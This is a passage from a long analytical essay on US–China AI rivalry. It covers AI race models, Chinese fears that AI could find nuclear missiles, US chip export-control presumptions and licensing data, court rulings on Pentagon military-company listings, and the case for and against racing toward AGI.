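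Whether −20 is realistic depends on how much a state would lose by falling behind. Americans had this argument about the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had a wide enough margin of safety to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought catastrophe was almost certain if the Soviet Union got the weapon first. For much of military AI, the opponents' position looks stronger. A country with a large nuclear arsenal would not lose its independence if a rival fielded better scouting robots a year earlier. It might lose it if the rival's AI could disarm that arsenal, so both countries' fears about AI are most serious when they concern nuclear weapons.

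Both sides can also make the offensive realist argument. If the United States should arm because it cannot know China's intentions, then China, which cannot know American intentions either, should arm too. Each then gets a payoff of 4, and neither can treat the other's arming as evidence of ambition, since a peaceful state would have done the same.

### Races and what the racers know

In a race between rivals who mistrust each other, more information can make matters worse. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman reached this conclusion in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), a model of teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a level of safety precautions from 0 to 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus precautions wins. The probability of a disaster that harms everyone is 1 minus the winner's precautions.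 The model also includes "enmity", which measures how much a team dislikes a rival's safe victory. At full enmity, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as the disaster.

The effect of information is easiest to see with two teams at full enmity, each with a skill level equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. Calculating each team's best choice gives the following results.

| What each team knows | Average probability of disaster |
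|---|---|
| Neither team's skill | 0% |
| Only its own skill | 33% |
| Both teams' skill | 42% |

If nobody knows who is ahead, a team that cuts its precautions gives up more in safety than it gains in its chance of winning, so both teams take full precautions. A team that knows it is weak has less to lose, so it cuts them. If both teams' skill levels are public, the weaker team drops every precaution to catch up, and the leader takes only as many as its lead allows. The probability of disaster is 90% with a lead of 0.1 and zero with a lead of 1 or more. Public knowledge of skill is therefore most dangerous when the race is close, and does no harm when one side is far ahead. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager have since compared private and public knowledge of capability in technology races between states.

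Enmity matters about as much as information. If each team thinks a rival's safe victory is only half as bad as a disaster, the 42% falls to 23%. A government that presumes its rival's lead is a mortal threat puts itself in the 42% case.

These results depend on strong assumptions. The model describes a race with one winner, in which every precaution slows development. This may suit a race to the first superintelligent system, but armies will go on buying and improving drones for decades, and they have no use for a drone that attacks its own side. The model also concerns information about capability. In the trust game, information about intentions could make both states safer, because a peaceful state that could prove it was peaceful would remove the reason to arm. But intelligence agencies find it much easier to collect information about capability, such as benchmark scores showing that Chinese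 models are three months behind.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, since it is not obviously talking or behaving in public as if it were. They warn that China may feel compelled to start racing if Americans keep insisting that it already has.

### Why China worries about its missiles

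Chinese military writing can show how the United States looks to a rival. On 23 November 2026 the New York Times published a review by its chief China correspondent, Chris Buckley, of more than 100 recent Chinese civilian and military studies. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* that the researchers fear AI could help American forces detect, track and strike China's nuclear missiles faster.

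China's nuclear deterrent depends on enough of its missiles surviving a surprise attack to hit back. An attacker that could destroy them all would have much less to fear from starting a nuclear war, and could threaten one to get its way over Taiwan. China has about 620 warheads, according to a Federation of American Scientists estimate cited by the Times. The United States and Russia each have around 1,800 deployed and more in reserve.

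A modest improvement in finding missiles can greatly increase the chance that a strike destroys them all. Suppose that China has 100 missiles able to reach the United States, and that an American strike has a 90% chance of finding and destroying each one. On average ten survive, and the chance that none survives is about one in 38,000. If AI raises the 90% to 99%, only one survives on average, and the chance that none survives is 37%. China could reduce that to 13% by building another 100 missiles. This calculation treats each missile's survival as independent, which understates China's risk of losing them all, because a technique that finds one mobile launcher will probably find others.

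The studies cover several dangers besides detection. Two researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences in Beijing wrote that AI could shorten American nuclear decision-making from the usual 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. Noude (2026) reports in *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* that two military institutes also published an analysis this year of false data that AI might amplify. Other studies examine how AI could help China's own hypersonic and ballistic missiles get past an opponent's defences. An American analyst could read those as preparation for attack, although a country that expects to have only a few missiles left after being attacked would also want them to get through.

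Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology told the Times that nobody is handing launch decisions to AI, but that AI will now shape all the information leaders use to decide whether to launch. Human control is only partly reassuring, since a president deciding alone could still start a war because of a mistaken warning.

### Could AI find the missiles?

Noude points out that the review contains no evidence that AI can already locate Chinese missiles, least of all mobile or hidden ones. Missiles on submarines are the hardest to find, but *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the American company OpenAI, describes how that might change. In its hypothetical scenario, AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold by 2030, so by 2040 the field has advanced as much as it otherwise would in a century. The US Navy plans twelve Columbia-class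 submarines to carry nuclear missiles. Before the last one was first deployed, undersea sensing would already be fifty years beyond what planners had expected at the end of that submarine's service.

Pruet and colleagues offer this scenario to motivate their discussion, not as a forecast. The tenfold figure is an assumption, and faster science need not produce a matching gain in detection. Engineers still have to build sensors and test them at sea, AI doesn't change how sound and light travel through water, and the side with the submarines can use AI to make them quieter. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could defeat attempts to disarm a nuclear power and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. The Soviet Union spent heavily on new ways of finding American submarines, with little success.

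The scenario is about American submarines, so the danger it describes applies to both countries. A Chinese analyst who presumes a threat is still likely to read it differently, because it comes from a company that works with the US government and describes a technology that would also threaten Chinese submarines. The analyst can't check whether anyone in the United States is building that technology. Rendall and colleagues add that states may become quick to fire in a crisis even if their fears of a first strike are unfounded. A false belief about American AI could therefore be nearly as dangerous as a true one.

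### From Chinese studies to Chinese policy

The studies are reasonably good evidence that many Chinese military researchers are worried, but weaker evidence of what China's leaders believe. Buckley's review quotes no official statement from Beijing. The researchers may want funding, and a reporter looking for studies of AI and nuclear weapons will find people who think the combination is important. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Some Things You Need to Know About that New York Times Article*, written about an earlier report on Chinese nuclear thinking, advises analysts to consider an author's qualifications, the intended audience and the context, which press reports rarely have room for. The same caution applies to Chinese papers that alarm Americans. A reader who dismisses these fears as the views of a few academics should also hesitate to treat a paper on robot assaults as army policy.

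China's actions are consistent with the fear but don't prove it. In July 2026 China test-launched a long-range missile from a submarine, and it has built about 320 missile silos in its northern deserts. The silos can't be hidden, but attacking them would use up many warheads. Aiming two at each silo would take about 640, more than a third of what the United States has deployed. Liang (2026) reports that, according to American intelligence, China has put missiles in only a third of the silos at its new bases. An attacker who didn't know which silos held missiles would have to target them all.

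Others read the build-up as a sign of ambition. Ellis (2025), in *The Challenge of a Rising, Nuclear-Armed China*, considers it almost certain that China now has purposes beyond defensive deterrence, mainly because it managed with a small arsenal when the American and Russian ones were much larger than they are today. This is a fair point against the view that China is simply responding to the number of American warheads, but a weaker one against the fear in the Chinese studies, which concerns the United States' ability to find missiles and shoot them down.

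*China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) offers a third explanation, based on Chinese sources. Zhang argues that since the 1960s the size of China's nuclear force has followed its leaders' view of who their main adversary is. China built its 1980s force against the Soviet Union, and the arsenal has more than doubled since 2019 as the country faces a new adversary. If Zhang is right, American policy influences the size of the Chinese arsenal, whether or not the leaders' view of the United States is justified. The growth also began before today's most capable AI models existed, which suggests that AI is at most an additional motive.

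Whatever started the build-up, each country now cites the other's response. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) lists American concern about China's growing arsenal as one reason the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026 without a successor. The United States is also planning much larger missile defences, the "Golden Dome", whose task would be easier if few Chinese missiles survived a first strike. According to Noude's account of the Times review, fear of American AI could make China less willing to accept limits on its arsenal. Zhao's *Untangling the Nuclear Knot* (2026) attributes the state of the relationship more to widening gaps in perception than to deliberate design.

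As with Japan in the 1930s, the appearance of a spiral does not prove that this is one. The two countries would disagree about Taiwan even if each understood the other's fears perfectly. For such cases, Jervis advises choosing policies that will not fail disastrously if their underlying assumption is wrong. Some American analysts around 1960 thought both sides would benefit if the Soviet Union protected its missiles in hardened silos, since a Soviet leader who did not fear a surprise attack would have less reason to launch first. If Washington took the same view today, it would accept survivable Chinese missiles and forgo AI systems designed to hunt them.

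Such a policy has drawbacks. Jervis acknowledges that a less vulnerable rival is harder to coerce and may feel safe enough to commit aggression elsewhere, which in China's case could mean against Taiwan. The policy would also be difficult to make convincing, because China could not easily verify that the United States had decided against training a model to find Chinese launchers. The Soviet Union, by contrast, could see for itself that its silos were hard.

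## How export licences and military-company lists assign the burden of proof

American law contains several written presumptions about Chinese AI that set out who has to prove what. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which advanced chips companies may sell to China. The Pentagon publishes a list of companies that it links to the Chinese military. An exporter who cannot produce the required evidence usually loses the sale, but when a company on the Pentagon's list challenges its listing in court, the government has to produce evidence.

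### Three defaults

Exporters first have to work out whether a product needs a licence. If it does, officials judge the application under one of three policies. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse by default. Under a presumption of approval, they approve unless they find a reason to refuse. Under case-by-case review, they weigh the facts of each application without a default.

Suppose a Chinese hospital orders fifty restricted chips, and nobody can find out whether it shares a computing centre with the army. Officials would refuse the licence under a presumption of denial and grant it under a presumption of approval. They could do either under case-by-case review, but the exporter cannot ship until they decide, so a lack of evidence still hurts the applicant more than the government.

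The default also affects who applies. When the bureau moved some chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review in January 2026, it expected about 100 more applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply if they have a chance of approval. A presumption of denial therefore prevents more sales than the bureau refuses. It also keeps officials from learning about harmless buyers, since an exporter who expects a refusal has no reason to collect evidence that a buyer is harmless.

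### The reasoning behind the 2022 controls

The United States introduced its first broad controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022, requiring a licence to export chips above a performance limit to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains the reasoning. Citing the American intelligence agencies' 2023 threat assessment, the bureau says China wants to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. It says large AI models can help design weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, and can make military planning and logistics faster and more accurate, and that developing such models takes powerful chips.

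The bureau judged intent once, for China as a whole, and then looked only at the chip. In Singer's formula, which multiplies capability by intent, every Chinese buyer therefore gets the same value for intent, whether it makes missiles or films. The 2018 law behind the controls permits this because it directs the bureau to control items that "could be used" in military programmes that threaten the United States. Officials do not have to show that anyone plans to use them that way. Xie Hui objects to this step from possible use to threat.

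One practical argument for ignoring the buyer's plans is that officials in Washington would have trouble checking a promise about how the buyer will use a chip, but they can look up the chip's performance. The same chip can train a shopping assistant or process radar data, and its owner can resell it or rent it out.

A performance limit gives companies a reason to design chips that fall just below it. A year after the first rule, the bureau found that some chips outside the controls could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted chips, and it lowered the limits. By then Chinese companies had bought many of the uncontrolled chips. In its December 2024 technical report on its V3 model, DeepSeek said it had trained the model on 2,048 H800s, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rule.

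The controls also cover chips made outside the United States with American technology, software or tools. It is extremely difficult to make chips above the limits without any of these, so the controls apply widely, including to Taiwanese and South Korean manufacturers.

### Presuming that a chip is for a data centre

Foundries such as Taiwan's TSMC manufacture chips that other companies design. A foundry knows how small the transistors are, but it may have to rely on the customer to say how the finished product will perform. In October 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found silicon that TSMC had made, although TSMC was not allowed to supply Huawei.

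The bureau had told foundries to be suspicious of any chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. It later recognised that some chips with fewer transistors also exceeded the performance limits, and that a customer could order dies (the bare pieces of silicon) just below the threshold and have another company combine them. Two dies of 45 billion transistors each would make a package with 90 billion, more than the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100. A foundry could not always detect this from the design, because contracts might forbid it to look and a design file does not reliably reveal performance.

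In January 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security reversed the burden of proof. ArentFox Schiff, an American law firm, explains that the rule covers logic chips made with "16/14 nanometer" or more advanced technology, and those that use non-planar transistors. When a foundry or packaging company wants to export such a chip, the bureau presumes that the chip belongs to the most tightly controlled category and was designed or marketed for data centres. The 16-nanometre generation is about ten years old and is used in televisions, cars and cheap phones, so most of the chips the presumption covers have nothing to do with AI.

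Companies had three ways to overcome the presumption. They could show that the chip's designer was on the bureau's approved list or met its criteria for an authorised designer. The foundry could package the chip itself and confirm that the finished product had fewer than 30 billion transistors. Or a packaging company approved by the bureau could do both. According to the South Korean trade newspaper Electronic Times, small designers without approved status mostly relied on the transistor count, and the bureau had approved 24 packaging companies worldwide, six of them Korean.

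The bureau was trying to find out whether a chip was a disguised AI chip, and none of this evidence concerns military use. A company could escape the presumption even if it made a 25-billion-transistor chip for a missile, although other export rules on weapons might still stop it. Proving that hospitals were the only customers would not help the designer of an unusually large chip for medical scanners escape it.

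The presumption was sensible for that narrower purpose. The bureau said exactly what would rebut it and chose a number that engineers can check, so a harmless company could pass. Most designers of car chips could rebut the presumption with a count, whereas Saddam Hussein could never have dispelled Washington's suspicions that way. The bureau also put the burden on firms with direct access to the chip, and Sachs's defence of a strong precautionary principle works best when the burden falls on those with such access.

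Approval takes time, and in a rule that took effect in April, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) gave designers until 31 December 2026 to apply for the approved list. Applicants may count as authorised for 180 days after that. This lets the bureau temporarily trust a company while checking its record, which is less damaging than stopping its production.

### The H200 moves to case-by-case review

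A year after the foundry rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption of denial for Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and less powerful chips exported from the United States to buyers in China or Macau. The bureau now reviews licence applications for these chips case by case if the exporter meets a list of conditions.

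The chip must have a total processing performance below 21,000, which is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The H200 comes to about 15,800 by Nvidia's published specifications. The chip's memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can fetch data, must be below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and the chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule appeared.

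The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay orders from American customers or take up factory capacity needed to make similar or better chips for the United States. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of shipments to American customers. If Nvidia has delivered 900,000 H200s in the United States, it can send at most 450,000 to China, so China cannot receive more than a third of the two countries' combined total.

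Buyers have to screen their own customers and prevent unauthorised people from using the chips remotely. The exporter must list remote users that are based in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose parent companies are. Before each shipment, a US-headquartered laboratory with no financial interest in the sale must test a sample of the chips in the United States.

The exporter still has to provide all the evidence, but much of it is about American supply. The laboratory checks that a chip is no more powerful than labelled, which doesn't help predict who will use it. The exporter must also certify that the sale breaks no rules on prohibited users and uses, including military ones, and customer screening should help with this. But a buyer that passes screening can later use the same chip for military work.

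In explaining the change, the bureau cited American technological superiority and the benefits of leading in AI. It did not cite new evidence about China's intentions or new restraint by China's army. The H200 has more memory than the older H100 and can do the same military work, so by the bureau's own 2025 account the danger remained. The bureau now aimed to keep China's computing capability below America's instead of keeping such chips out of China altogether.

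The old presumption of denial still applies to many buyers outside China. It covers a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia, although the company's data centre in Shanghai can get case-by-case review for the same chip. The difference makes some sense as a way to force shipments through American testing, but it would be hard to explain by how dangerous the buyer is, since the Chinese army can reach a building in Shanghai more easily than one in Malaysia.

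### Approvals for 879,868 chips

On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the export control law to publish normally secret licensing records. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) reports that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that the bureau had approved more than 879,000. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) gives the exact figure. According to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), a Reuters report, the approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026, so the period begins shortly before the new rule.

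Newspapers that describe these approvals as sales overstate them. The bureau's tables, dated 11 May, are labelled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Nvidia has said it stopped shipping H200s to China despite receiving some licences. The tables do not show whether any of the approved chips arrived later or by another route.

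| Buyer | Nvidia chips approved | AMD chips approved |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance and a subsidiary | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent and a subsidiary | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | — |
| DiDi | — | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | — | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | — |
| BYD | 4,000 | — |

These buyers account for 572,000 of the approved chips. They run shopping sites, video apps, a taxi service and a car factory, so they have obvious civilian uses for AI. The repeated figure of 75,000 looks more like a standard allowance for each seller and buyer than a separate estimate of how each company would use the chips, though the officials may have had reasons that are not in the tables.

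The bureau approved about 26% of the chips companies requested. This is some evidence that case-by-case review differs from a presumption of approval, but it isn't enough to work out the refusal rate, because some of the other applications may have been pending. The committee also accuses Nvidia of asking to use possible smuggling fronts for some sales. If that is right, the applications contained useful evidence of diversion, and a blanket refusal would have given companies less reason to submit them.

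### Renting the chips instead

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import a restricted chip could often rent time on one in another country and have the results sent back. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from an American law firm, traces this to a 2009 advisory opinion. In it, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that providing computing power over a network was not an export, a view it confirmed in 2014.

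The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, narrows this gap. Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Officials review applications case by case. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council drafted the rule, and presents it as bringing remote access into line with existing controls on shipments.

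Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the limit at a combined processing performance of 12 million, or about 760 H200s. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot stay below the limit by spreading the work over several buildings. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after buying its chips. Operators that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

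Operators and their suppliers must therefore investigate who owns their customers and how much computing each one uses. They can avoid the licence requirement by staying below the limit, without showing that the computing is civilian. The PLA laboratory that asked for sixteen H100s would need only about 2% of the permitted amount, so this control would not stop it from renting the same computing power abroad, though rules on military users might. The bureau is mainly trying to prevent Chinese companies from training and running very large models.

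Operators need no licence for one civilian use, commercial recommender systems (the software that picks the next video or product to show someone), because the bureau thinks they do not pose the same threat. This exemption is the only one of these chip rules in which the kind of work can rebut the presumption. It may be difficult to police, because the hardware that ranks videos can also train a language model, and the operator would have to know what its customer was running.

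The bureau also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it considers likely places for diversion. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporters report the shipments. The bureau presumes a risk of diversion based on location and accepts American ownership as a rebuttal. Two otherwise identical data centres in Johor can therefore face different rules if one has a parent company in Seattle and the other has one in Kuala Lumpur.

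### When counting transistors no longer helps

The November rule also changed the presumption for foundries. According to Electronic Times, the two transistor-counting methods are no longer available for designers that are based, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered, in China, Russia, other countries of concern or the five countries above. Their chips can overcome the presumption only if the designer is approved or authorised; otherwise the manufacturer needs a licence.

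The change was meant to stop Chinese investors from setting up front companies in Southeast Asia, splitting an AI chip into pieces below the transistor limit and having Taiwanese or Korean foundries make them. The original test was vulnerable to this because a transistor count at the factory doesn't show what someone will assemble later. But the change removes the one piece of evidence that an honest designer could produce quickly and cheaply.

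A Singaporean company might design a chip with 2 billion transistors to control car brakes. In October its foundry could clear the chip by packaging it and confirming the transistor count. Since 19 November that count has had no legal weight, though it is still very good evidence that the chip could not train a large model. The bureau must now be satisfied about the company. Because the presumption now applies to the designer instead of the product, the designer cannot rebut it by making a harmless product.

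This burden of proof has already affected trade. Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, reported on 22 November that TSMC had stopped deliveries while customers proved that their chips complied, and that phone, television and car chips were at risk. The pause does little harm if it ends once the paperwork is done, but if it lasts, false alarms will harm companies that nobody suspects of making weapons. Customers might also turn to Chinese foundries, which can make chips of this older generation and which the bureau cannot supervise.

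| Rule | Who has to bring evidence | What the evidence must show | Does military use matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022, chip exports | Exporter | The chip is below the performance limits, or officials should make an exception | As the reason for the rule, but not as the test |
| January 2025, foundries | Foundry or packaging company | The designer is approved or authorised, or the transistor count is low enough | No |
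| January 2026, H200 and similar | Exporter, with help from the buyer and a laboratory | Performance, American supply, volume and customer screening | Partly, through a certificate about prohibited users and uses |
| November 2026, foundries | Designers in listed countries, through their manufacturers | The designer is approved or authorised | No |
| November 2026, remote access | Chip suppliers and data centre operators | Customers' ownership and the amount of computing they use | Only indirectly, through the exemption for recommender systems |

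### Have the controls slowed Chinese AI?

The best evidence that the controls matter comes from Chinese developers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. DeepSeek reported in its December 2025 paper on V3.2 that the model had narrower world knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less computing power. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, had told a Beijing conference that serving customers took up most of his team's computing power. Lin put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at less than 20%.

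Developers who want subsidies or cheaper chips have a motive to complain, but the paper on V3.2 is more persuasive than an interview because companies seldom publicise the reasons their products fall short. Chinese manufacturers could not easily make up the shortage. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could produce at most 200,000 AI chips that year. The bureau later approved more than four times that number of American chips for China in six months.

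Chinese models have nevertheless stayed within a few months of American ones on public tests. This is weaker evidence that the controls have failed than critics take it to be, because nobody knows how Chinese developers would have done with as many chips as they wanted. They might have been level or ahead. The small gap does rule out the strongest hope for the controls, that a chip shortage would keep Chinese laboratories years behind.

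The controls were also incomplete. The bureau wrote in January 2025 that they had been effective but had not entirely prevented diversion, and DeepSeek could buy its H800s legally until the bureau lowered the limits. A study of Chinese models in 2025 therefore measures the effect of late and incomplete controls, and cannot show how well strict ones would have worked.

The effect on the PLA is harder still to estimate. An army laboratory that needs sixteen chips can probably find them, despite the controls, in a country that has hundreds of thousands. The controls are more likely to affect the army through civilian companies, because DeepSeek or Alibaba will produce weaker models for soldiers to download if they have fewer chips. This is the best justification for restricting civilian buyers who have no military plans. It also means that a false alarm certainly harms those companies, while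 the benefit of the restrictions depends on how much the army would gain from getting a slightly better model slightly sooner.

### The case for selling and the case for refusing

Supporters of strict controls can argue that refusing a licence keeps options open, because Washington can approve a chip later but cannot recall one that is already in a Chinese data centre. They also point to the requests for American chips in Chinese military tenders. Their argument requires only the belief that more computing would help a rival that might become dangerous, not a precise forecast of Chinese intentions.

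Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025, saying that the company's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from 95% to 50% and that the restrictions had spurred Chinese competitors. Nvidia has an interest in selling chips, but part of the argument can be checked without trusting the company. Refusing a licence can also limit Washington's options, because Chinese developers who move to Huawei's chips and write their software for those chips become harder to restrict later.

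Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, made a similar argument in July 2025, saying he wanted Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". That would work only if China allowed it. Later that month, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia and told it to explain the alleged risk of backdoors in the H20 chip and submit supporting documents. Nvidia replied that its chips contained no backdoors or kill switches.

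Beijing had asked Nvidia to prove a negative, as Washington often asks Chinese companies to do. The suspicion had some basis, because some members of Congress wanted chips to report their location so that officials could catch smugglers. This feature would reassure Washington about where a chip was but alarm Beijing about who controlled it. Both governments can therefore restrict the same sale, each presuming that the other would use the chip against it.

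Supporters and critics disagree mainly about how much harm comes from allowing a dangerous sale and how much comes from blocking a harmless one. Supporters think that a few months of computing could matter greatly in a war over Taiwan and that lost sales matter little. Critics think that the chips would mostly run shopping sites and that the lasting effect of blocking sales will be a Chinese industry that no longer needs American suppliers. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports one premise of each side, since Chinese laboratories are short of chips but the shortage has not kept them far behind.

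### Xiaomi and the limits of dual use

Exporters have little chance of testing these presumptions in court. The Export Control Reform Act exempts the bureau's decisions from the usual requirements for public notice and comment, and from the ordinary law on judicial review of federal agencies. The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies has no such exemption, so judges have been able to examine the government's evidence.

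In January 2021 the Pentagon put Xiaomi, a Chinese maker of phones and household gadgets, on its military-company list under a 1998 law. An order by President Trump would have barred Americans from buying its shares. Xiaomi sued, and on 12 March Judge Rudolph Contreras of the federal district court in Washington stopped the government from enforcing the listing.

The Pentagon had relied mainly on the facts that Xiaomi was investing heavily in 5G and artificial intelligence, which the Pentagon called essential to modern military operations, and that its founder, Lei Jun, had received an award from a Chinese ministry for his services to socialism with Chinese characteristics. Contreras found this inadequate because both technologies were becoming standard in consumer electronics and the ministry had given the same award to hundreds of other entrepreneurs. The law allowed the Pentagon to list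 only companies that were owned by, controlled by or affiliated with the Chinese military or government, or were part of the defence industry, and he read "affiliated" as meaning effective control or common ownership.

The Pentagon had to meet only a low standard of proof, "substantial evidence", which means enough for a reasonable person to accept a conclusion, even if the evidence doesn't show that the conclusion is more likely than not. It failed to do so. Contreras had issued only a preliminary injunction, based on Xiaomi's likelihood of winning, but the government dropped the case in May and removed Xiaomi from the list. By then he had also blocked the listing of Luokung, a Chinese mapping company.

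If the Bureau of Industry and Security had to meet the same test for each Chinese buyer, it would lose most of its chip controls. Companies want the chips because they are investing in AI, and under the ruling that investment does not show a military connection. But the bureau is assessing what might happen to a product, whereas a judge deciding whether to label a company military is assessing that company, and a government can reasonably restrict a product without accusing every customer of military ties.

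### DJI, Hesai and a wider definition

Congress had already written a broader law for the list, Section 1260H. It covers companies that belong to the Chinese military or act for it, and any "military-civil fusion contributor" to the Chinese defence industry. Military-civil fusion is Beijing's policy of sharing technology between civilian firms and the armed forces. A company can count as a contributor through ties to certain government programmes, ministries or industrial zones. The Pentagon is now barred from buying from listed companies, and other customers and investors tend to treat a listing as a warning.

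In 2024 Hesai, which makes laser sensors that help cars detect their surroundings, sued the Pentagon over its place on the military-company list. During the lawsuit the Pentagon removed the company and immediately listed it again with more evidence. The case made the government do more research but brought the company little benefit, and in July 2025 Judge Paul Friedman upheld the second listing.

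In September 2025 Friedman also upheld the listing of DJI, the world's largest maker of civilian drones. He rejected several of the Pentagon's claims for lack of evidence, including the claim that the Chinese Communist Party owned or controlled the company. But he accepted that DJI had received state benefits through its recognition as a national technology centre, and that its drones had substantial military as well as civilian uses. Soldiers had flown modified versions in Ukraine. DJI replied that its policies forbade military use, but Friedman considered those policies irrelevant to whether the technology contributed to the defence industry.

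DJI lost, but the government failed to prove the accusation that sounds most serious, control by the party, and won on a narrower one. Friedman decided both cases on the evidence, not on a procedural technicality. Both listings stayed in force after the rulings, and both companies appealed.

Dual use counts for much more under the newer law than it did in Xiaomi's case, but Friedman still required evidence of a link to the Chinese state. The outcomes differed as much because Congress had changed the law as because the companies were different. DJI's drones had reached a battlefield, which is better evidence than an investment plan, but the law did not require the Pentagon to show that DJI wanted them there, so a company cannot rebut such a listing by proving that its intentions are peaceful.

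The list also has less influence on chip licences than its name suggests. Inquisitr reports that Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are all on the Pentagon's 2026 list of Chinese military companies, although the Commerce Department had approved AI chips for each of them. The Pentagon listed some of these buyers only after their approvals, but Tencent had been on the list since January 2025, before the Commerce Department approved 150,000 advanced chips for it and its subsidiary.

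## How the presumption is used to argue for racing, sabotage and agreement

Washington has to decide what to do if a Chinese advance in AI could settle the military balance for good. People who take that possibility seriously have recommended building the decisive system first, sabotaging China's attempts to build it, and agreeing with Beijing that neither country will build it. These policies conflict, so the belief that a rival's advance may be decisive cannot justify any of them on its own. Each needs further premises, most of them about China.

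| Policy | What else has to be true |
|---|---|
| Race ahead | China is racing, or will race whatever the United States does. The winner gains a lasting advantage, and the United States can win without causing a war or a disaster. |
| Sabotage the rival's projects | Analysts can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one in time. The sabotage works, and the rival backs down instead of retaliating. |
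| Agree on a mutual limit | Both governments prefer a limit to a race, and each can check on the other well enough to keep to it. |

### The case for racing

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) identifies four assumptions behind the case for racing. The first is that developers can soon build artificial general intelligence (AGI). The second is that whoever controls AGI while competitors do not will have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate everyone else. The third is that a country's security depends on who gets that advantage. The fourth is that some other country is already racing for it or probably will.

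American officials and executives usually assert the fourth assumption without arguing for it. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The Trump administration put "Winning the Race" in the title of its 2025 AI Action Plan and called it imperative for the United States and its allies to win. OpenAI argued that some regulations, such as those on copyrighted material, would harm American prospects against China. For more recent examples, Rendall and colleagues quote Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, who wrote in August 2026 of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", and President Trump, who has proclaimed, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

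These statements contain a good deal of information about American aims and very little about Chinese ones. Trump's claim that the United States is leading China doesn't show what China is aiming for, because a country can be ahead of a competitor that has a different goal.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whose research both papers cite, looked for evidence that China is pursuing AGI in this way. He found none in its public rhetoric or in its visible investment and concentration of resources. He concluded that people associated with the United States had constructed and promoted the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence almost entirely by themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that governments in a real race would probably spend far more on the most advanced systems, stop researchers from moving abroad, and prevent companies from publishing model weights, the numbers needed to run a model.

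This evidence doesn't rule out a Chinese race, because a government could conceal its intentions. The evidence also changes over time. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2025 news report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence, and Beijing has since reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Doing so would remove one of the signs that China is not racing, although Beijing might simply want to charge for access. For now, a Chinese analyst has much better public evidence that the United States is racing than an American analyst has that China is.

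### Would the winner dominate?

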